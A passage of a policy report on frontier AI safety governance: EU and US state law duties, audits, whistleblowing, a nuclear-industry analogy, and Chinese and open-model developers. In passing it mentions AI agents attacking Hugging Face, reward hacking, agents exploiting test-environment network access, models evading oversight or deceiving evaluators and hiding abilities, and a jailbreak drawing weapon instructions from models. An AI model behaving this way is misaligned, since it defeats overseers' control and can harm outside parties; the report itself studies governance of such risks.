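The only training duty in the table has little to do with safety research. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025 to companies that supply AI systems or use them at work. It originally required them to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The European Commission later proposed lifting this duty from companies, but lawmakers kept a weaker version in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Companies must now take measures to "support the development of" AI literacy. The marked-up Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)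 includes a new sentence under which they need not guarantee any individual's level of literacy.

AI literacy here means the knowledge people need to deploy AI systems sensibly and be aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms. A bank could comply by teaching its staff that chatbots invent facts. A frontier developer could comply by teaching its engineers the same thing, which they would already know, without ever mentioning reward hacking or scalable oversight.

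The Omnibus also instructs the European AI Board, a body of officials from the member states, to recommend common objectives for AI literacy, and the Commission to publish examples of how to comply. A more useful objective would be that anyone who trains the most capable models should be able to explain the known ways their training methods fail. The board could recommend this without a new law, but companies could ignore the recommendation. Nobody appears to have measured whether Article 4 has changed what staff know.

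### The state of the art in the EU Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act brings safety research into law by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them with methods that reflect the state of the art. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out a way to comply. Companies can decline to sign it, but must then show that they comply by other means.

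The code's Safety and Security chapter treats the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. Best practice is what companies already accept among themselves. Suppose researchers find that models pass a popular safety test only because they recognise it as a test. A developer bound to best practice could keep using the test as long as its competitors did, but one bound to the state of the art would have to know about the finding and either change the test or justify keeping it. The regulator's staff would also need to know the research to judge that justification.

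The chapter also commits signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and independently checking the most serious risks, and to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Signatories agree to promote a healthy risk culture. The code's examples include leaders who let staff challenge decisions, and anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns and understand the company's safety framework. Such surveys would supply some of the missing evidence on what staff at frontier developers know, but signatories don't have to publish the results.

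OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could start fining providers of these models in August 2026, so there has been little time for enforcement. There appears to be no public study of whether signatories have kept their promises on risk culture.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Signatories narrow this gap by agreeing to assess risks throughout a model's life, but the Act itself is weakest during training and testing, when the incidents of summer 2026 happened.

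### What American states require

Three US states have passed laws for frontier AI developers. The laws' main requirements apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
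| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | Company describes its use of them | Company describes its use of them | Annual audit |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Removed from the version passed in 2025 | Yes |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each large developer to publish a safety framework covering ten topics. The company must explain how it approaches outside standards and "industry-consensus best practices", how it decides that a model is dangerous, and what it does about the danger. It must also address models it uses only internally, including the risk that one of them evades human oversight. Someone at the company therefore has to think about a central problem in safety research and write an answer.

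A developer can comply with SB 53 even if its approach to safety is weak. The bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Best practice is also a lower bar than the EU's state of the art, because a new finding doesn't count as best practice until the industry agrees on it. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a federal law should let agencies turn good industry practices into minimum requirements.

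California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied, according to *Fortune*, that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. The dispute shows that outsiders can use the law to hold a company to its own text. It also gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, which are harder to break.

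The $1 million fine is unlikely to deter companies by itself, since it is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company with these duties. Publicity and the risk of being caught making a false statement, which the law also forbids, probably matter more.

New York first passed a stricter law. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the 2025 version required companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed and replaced that version, and the governor signed the new one on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The new version takes its categories of developer from California, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*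 (2026). The firm warns that both states' laws could be prime targets because President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

#### Incidents that nobody has to report

The whole industry could learn about hazards from mandatory accident reports, but the state laws define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. In California and Illinois, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts if a model uses it to subvert its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to provoke this behavior. Under these definitions, OpenAI might not have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

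Other developers would learn little even from the incidents that qualify, because both states keep individual reports confidential and publish only anonymous totals, partly to protect trade secrets and security. California's first totals are due from January 2027 and Illinois's by January 2029, so there are no official figures yet on how well companies comply.

#### Who can safely speak up

California forbids developers to punish or silence a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, update the person who made the report each month on their response, and show the reports to directors every quarter. This last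 rule could raise awareness a lot, because it informs the people who control the schedule of engineers' worries.

However, SB 53 defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. A member of a safety team clearly qualifies, but an engineer who designs training data may not. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer if she reported a breach of SB 53, but she would be less protected if she reported a danger that broke no rule.

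Protection also depends on whom the employee tells. The law covers reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with the power to act. It doesn't mention outside evaluators, so it probably wouldn't protect an employee who took a concern only to an assessor working inside the company. Two of the safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 believed they had lost their jobs over this kind of contact. Illinois's law has a similar list, which omits even the auditors that the law requires.

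New York's legislators removed whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act before passing it in 2025. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, explained that the state's labour law already covered most of the same conduct, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*.

#### Illinois's annual audit

An early draft of California's law would have required annual audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped them (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). Illinois then became the first state to require them. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. The audit checks whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The auditor's report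 must also assess whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The question about authority is a more direct check on what companies do than any of the duties to publish. An auditor could ask, for example, how often the head of safety objected to a release and what happened next. But the law guarantees the auditor access to materials and does not mention interviews. A company could supply perfect documents even if its engineers could not name the threshold that should stop their training run. An auditor could detect this gap by interviewing a random sample of engineers from outside the safety team.

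Illinois forbids auditors and developers to hold financial interests in each other and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, who may want to be hired again. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied the same conflict of interest among pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The safety of an AI model is much harder to measure than pollution, so an auditor who wants to please the developer has even more room for generous judgments. Illinois already charges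 developers for the cost of running its law, so it could plausibly collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These measures resemble some of the duties under Illinois law, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

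The companies' record on an earlier set of promises is mixed. In 2023 the Biden White House collected voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust from AI companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 of these companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting models from theft was only 17%. This probably understates what the companies did, since they have good reason to keep security measures secret, but it still means that outsiders had no way to check one of the most important promises.

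### How the nuclear industry made operators learn

Nuclear power is the best-documented case of an industry that forced its members to learn about safety. The case begins in September 1977, when a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that the same mistake could be far more serious elsewhere and proposed clearer instructions, but the instructions did not reach the other plants. In March 1979 operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, made the same mistake, and about half of the core melted.

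The presidential commission on the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By December 1979 the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which puts pressure on them in several ways:

1. Teams of INPO staff and engineers from other plants inspect each plant about every two years. They watch people work as well as reading documents, and they grade the plant.
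2. INPO shares the grades at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives, so each one learns how his plants compare with the rest.
3. Plants report accidents and near misses to INPO, which sends the lessons to every other plant. At the next visit, inspectors check that the plant has acted on them.
4. INPO accredits the training of operators and other key staff.
5. The industry's mutual insurer takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums.

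Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), attributes much of INPO's influence to operators' fear that another accident anywhere could close every plant in the country, which gave each a stake in how the others behaved. He also finds that peer pressure had limits. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been asleep on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives left. Rees concludes that INPO needed the regulator in the background.

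Safety improved a great deal over these years. INPO's president, James Ellis, told the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that a typical plant had gone from seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO, because every US plant belonged to it, leaving no comparison group, and the regulator tightened its own rules in the same period. Both INPO and the regulator also overlooked a hazard at the Davis-Besse plant, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid and left only a thin inner lining.

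#### What would carry over to AI

Like nuclear plant operators in 1979, AI developers could all face harsh rules after a disaster at one company. Most of the other conditions differ. Nuclear inspectors could largely agree on what good operation looks like, while safety researchers still disagree about which tests of an AI model are informative. The nuclear regulator could also close a reactor, whereas the penalties for AI developers in California and Illinois are fines.

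Competition may be a smaller obstacle than it seems. In INPO's early years, most nuclear operators were local monopolies that lost nothing by helping each other. From the late 1990s, though, utilities sold about half of US reactors to companies that competed to sell electricity. Catherine Hausman, in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), compared the reactors that were sold with those that weren't, and found that safety got no worse after a sale and improved on some measures. But INPO had existed for two decades by then, and a safe reactor earns more because it shuts down less often. An AI developer may fall months behind its rivals by testing a model properly, and engineers from a rival could learn valuable secrets during an inspection.

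Sharing near misses would be the easiest practice to copy, because developers could describe how a safeguard failed without revealing how they trained the model. Anthropic found three incidents of its own only after OpenAI disclosed one, and regular sharing might have led it to look sooner.

### Whether duties produce more than paperwork

A company can meet most of these duties with documents that its engineers never read. Many authors spent little time on the NeurIPS broader impact statement. A frontier developer can hire a compliance team to write its framework, which would raise awareness of safety work among lawyers but not among the people who train the models. The paperwork could also do harm if it took up the time of the few people who know enough to run good tests.

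Defenders of legal duties can reply that a company's written safety framework gives safety staff leverage they would otherwise lack. If the framework requires a delay after a worrying test result, an engineer can show her manager the requirement and say that ignoring it is illegal. She couldn't say that about an open letter, and her manager can see the legal problem without sharing her fears.

Some evidence for this comes from corporate privacy. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed leading privacy officers for *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). The officers credited much of their influence to laws that made companies disclose data breaches and to a federal regulator with broad and unpredictable powers, both of which made executives want expert advice. Bamberger and Mulligan chose officers with a reputation for doing the job well, so the same laws may have produced little more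 than paperwork at other companies.

The two sides are describing different rules. An engineer can invoke a framework to raise an objection only if it contains a promise precise enough to quote, and California and Illinois let companies decide how precise their promises are. Lawmakers could require each framework to name at least one test result that would stop a training run and the person with the authority to stop it. This would add perhaps a page of paperwork, and anyone on the training team could use that page.

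### Conditions on public money

Public funders can impose duties without a new law, because researchers must accept the terms to get the money. Funders have long done this in biology. An American institution that takes National Institutes of Health money for genetic engineering must follow the agency's safety guidelines in all its genetic engineering work, whoever funds it, and must have a committee to review the hazards. The National Science Foundation requires universities to train the people it funds in responsible research, though studies of this sort of ethics training have found modest effects.

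Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI has tested a funding condition designed for AI research. It released grants only after applicants had described the risks their project posed to society and discussed them with a panel from several disciplines. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues report in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021) that the panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. In a survey afterwards, 58% of the researchers said the process had influenced the design of their project. The true share may be lower, because they were reporting on their own behaviour to colleagues who ran the scheme. Even so, Stanford's applicants considered the risks while they could still change the project, unlike most NeurIPS authors.

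Grants have little influence on frontier developers, which have far more money than any public funder would give them. But the developers' future staff train in university laboratories that depend on grants and increasingly on public computing time, since few universities can afford enough of their own. A public computing centre could ask anyone who wants to train a large model to name the dangerous capabilities it might acquire, the published tests for them and the result that would make the team stop. The centre could exempt projects below a certain size to keep the burden small. Because most academics would take the loss of computing time more seriously than a form, it could also refuse further time to teams that never reported their results.

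## Developers in China, open-model groups and newcomers

Most of the fellowships, safety courses and independent evaluators that serve frontier developers are in the United States and Britain. An engineer who trains models in Hangzhou is unlikely to join MATS or meet an evaluator from METR at work, and her company may have no safety team.

Chinese developers also meet at different events. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the World AI Conference in Shanghai was almost exclusively domestic until 2025. Foreign safety researchers now attend. *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, lists Yoshua Bengio among the speakers at Concordia's 2026 forum at the conference.

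Money may be a bigger obstacle than language or distance. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* describes meetings with people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full-time but found little beyond underfunded doctoral places and a handful of jobs. Foreign donors can't simply pay for a Chinese version of MATS, because a 2016 law requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public-security authorities oversee the system.

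The main duties in American state laws also do not cover many of these groups, because they apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 model with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a seventeenth of that threshold.

### How far open models lag

A group years behind the frontier could wait for others to find the hazards and publish remedies, but developers of open-weight models have much less time. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score (Epoch AI,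 *Open-weight models*). Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly less than Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier.

The true lag may be longer. In Epoch's test of reasoning about furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind. *How far behind are open models*, an online analysis, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. It also notes that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade the models' performance and make the gap look larger than it is.

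How many months an open-model group is behind the frontier can determine whether it has a safety remedy ready before release. Suppose a frontier developer discovers a hazard in a new model and takes two months to publish a remedy, which an open-model group then needs three months to test and adopt. A group four months behind the developer would release a model with the same hazard a month before the remedy was ready, while a group eight months behind would have three months to spare.

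Fixes made after release are also less useful for open models, because a company can patch or switch off a closed model but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Other developers then build on those weights, and roughly 70% of derivative models on Hugging Face now use a Chinese base model, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. *Red Lines* (2026), which argues that Chinese AI threatens American national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable systems. American companies also release open models, though usually not their best ones.

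### What Chinese developers have promised and published

In December 2024 an industry alliance within CAICT, a Chinese government think tank, published safety commitments signed by 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. AI Frontiers notes that they closely mirror the commitments that developers worldwide made at a summit in Seoul earlier that year. Chinese companies renewed and slightly expanded the pledges in July 2025, but DeepSeek did not take part. None of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by then, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

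That same month, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, worked with Concordia AI to publish a detailed framework for managing frontier risks, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. This work covered dangers that Chinese researchers had rarely examined, such as strategic deception. Commercial developers have published less, and the Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek still had no safety frameworks of their own.

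The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found results for 31 models, only nine of which had them by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The count excludes private tests and general claims that a model is safe. It also gives every release equal weight, so a company that publishes results for its best model and none for 20 minor variants scores under 5%. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. More worryingly, it found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control.

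Chinese developers have some contact with outside testers, mostly Chinese and state-backed ones. CAICT rated the safety of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in July 2025, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

#### Evidence from research papers

Technical papers are better evidence of what Chinese researchers know. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier safety over the previous six months and identified 11 research groups that produced a substantial share of them. ChinaTalk reports that Shanghai AI Laboratory alone accounts for about a tenth of the papers in Concordia's database. The knowledge may therefore be concentrated in institutes that don't train the leading commercial models.

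Some commercial teams do understand the problems, though. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes a June 2026 paper by Alibaba's Qwen team on rewarding coding agents. The team concluded that reward hacking is "not a bug that can be patched" but an inevitable result of optimising hard for an imperfect objective. Papers by other Chinese developers report agents that exploited network access their test environments allowed, or crashed internal systems. None of the papers reports an agent that broke out of a properly secured environment or harmed an outside company.

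Such incidents may have happened without becoming public. Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and many developers have no whistleblower policy. Z.ai once kept a public list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found. It later removed the list and now says on its website that it will publish such findings through state databases.

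A few developers in China show signs of changed practice. Concordia AI reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages and that Moonshot curbed the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. ByteDance has reportedly created a top-level AI data and safety department (TechNode, *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department*, 2026). The department's known work is mostly sourcing, cleaning and checking training data, so its name is weak evidence of a new commitment to safety research. But it would be well placed to apply such research because it controls the models' training data.

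### Whether the engagement is real

The overlap between Chinese and Western research is some evidence that Chinese concern is genuine. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China argues that China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem. In her view, this is how Chinese state media could mock Amodei's call for a slower pace while the government prepared further AI rules. ChinaTalk likewise blames a lack of independent funding and jobs more than a lack of concern.

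Sceptics reply that the Chinese government means something different by safety. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) responds to a claim that American and Chinese developers had reached a "surprising consensus" on safeguards. It argues that the Communist Party's goals constrain companies and scientists, and that some of what the state calls safety would count as unsafe in freer societies. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and Chinese standards for generative AI include political requirements, as Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) points out. A company could therefore employ a large *anquan* team that spends most of its time on censorship.

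Some test results also support the sceptics. China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that researchers used a simple trick to get instructions for making anthrax and explosives from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max. OpenAI had closed the same loophole long before. According to DeepSeek's own figures, its model failed against such tricks up to three times as often as comparable models.

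These tests show that the companies had not applied a well-known safeguard effectively. They don't show whether the engineers were unaware of the research, thought it unimportant or lacked the time to apply it. A company needs information if its engineers were unaware of the research, and more staff if they lacked the time.

China's latest AI Safety Governance Framework lists risks such as models that deceive their evaluators or hide their abilities, but SemiAnalysis found that it imposes no mandatory duties tied to a model's capability. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged in an earlier report that people could lose control of AGI, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The think tank evidently knew the argument and gave it less weight than many Western safety researchers do.

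### Comparing developers

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the most convenient way to compare companies across countries. For the July 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from published documents, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the index's overall results and its results for three of the six areas.

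| Developer | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D− | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | C− | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | C− | D− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D− | F | D− |
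| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D− |

A common objection is that the index rewards disclosure. Ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing, and a company that tests its models thoroughly but privately may get little credit in the other areas too. Dropping the information-sharing grades and counting the other five equally moves Alibaba just ahead of Z.ai and leaves every other company in the same place. But this answers only part of the objection, because experts can't grade a safety framework that nobody outside the company has seen.

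The grades for current harms suggest that secrecy lowers some companies' scores. These grades draw partly on benchmark results, which outsiders can produce without a company's help. Z.ai and Alibaba did better here than Meta, and the institute found that Alibaba performed better on benchmarks than expected. The institute attributes much of Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own initiative.

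DeepSeek's score fell from 1.02 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to 0.47 in July. Its practices may not have worsened, since the institute added two indicators on current harms and the experts' weights could have changed.

Distance from American and British safety groups can't explain all the low grades. xAI is an American company with easy access to fellows and evaluators, yet the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Mistral is based in France, where the EU's AI Act applies, but its leaders consistently play down frontier risks. A translated textbook would not help either company much, because Mistral's leaders would first have to accept that the risks are worth studying, and xAI would have to hire people to study them.

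### Ways to reach these groups

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI systems, such as copying or improving themselves without human approval. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, has taken part in the dialogues. He is also a leader of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's self-declared counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The association's founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI that might cause a catastrophe.

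This is a plausible sign that the dialogues have influenced policy, but Yao and his colleagues could have learned the same ideas from published research. Nobody appears to have traced a change in a developer's training or testing to the dialogues. The association was poorly equipped to spread the ideas within China because in 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, according to AI Frontiers.

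Translations and summaries can reach people who would never attend such a meeting. For example, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026), by two research assistants at Fudan University in Shanghai, presents the report's findings. Chinese researchers who publish at NeurIPS can already read English papers, so translations probably matter more for managers, officials and engineers outside research. No study seems to have examined whether readers understood or used the material. A publisher could begin by asking readers some months later which test or safeguard they had tried.

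Joint work requires people to engage more deeply, because co-authors have to agree on a method. Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei staff contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, and Chinese and Western testers now study many of the same risks with similar methods. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark noticed this convergence in Shanghai AI Laboratory's results. The testers could also have converged by reading each other's papers, so the similarity doesn't show what collaboration added. Politics also makes collaboration harder. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist, which doesn't forbid non-commercial contact but leaves researchers unsure where the limits are.

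Free tools have the clearest evidence of use. Shanghai AI Laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, free software from the UK AI Security Institute. A small newcomer could do the same without first reading hundreds of papers, though it would still have to choose the tests and interpret the results. It is not known whether the laboratory would have skipped any of its tests without Inspect.

Developers also release safety tools alongside open models. Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, for example, check users' requests and a model's answers for harmful content. These filters can help a company that wants a safe product, but anyone who downloads the main model can run it without them. The filters' download counts would therefore show interest in them, not how much harm they prevented. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, argues for combining technical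 safeguards with new standards and better preparation by society.

Investors and cloud providers could reach newcomers before they release anything, because a young company usually needs other people's money and computers. An investor could hold back part of its funding until an outside evaluator had tested the model. A cloud provider could place the same kind of conditions on its largest customers as a public computing centre could on its users. There appears to be no published evidence that either kind of condition has changed a developer's practice.

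Cloud conditions would also have gaps. A customer could move to a less demanding provider, and Alibaba rents out computing power while training its own models. Conditions that used California's threshold would not have covered Kimi K2.5, so providers would need a much lower threshold or one based on what the finished model can do.
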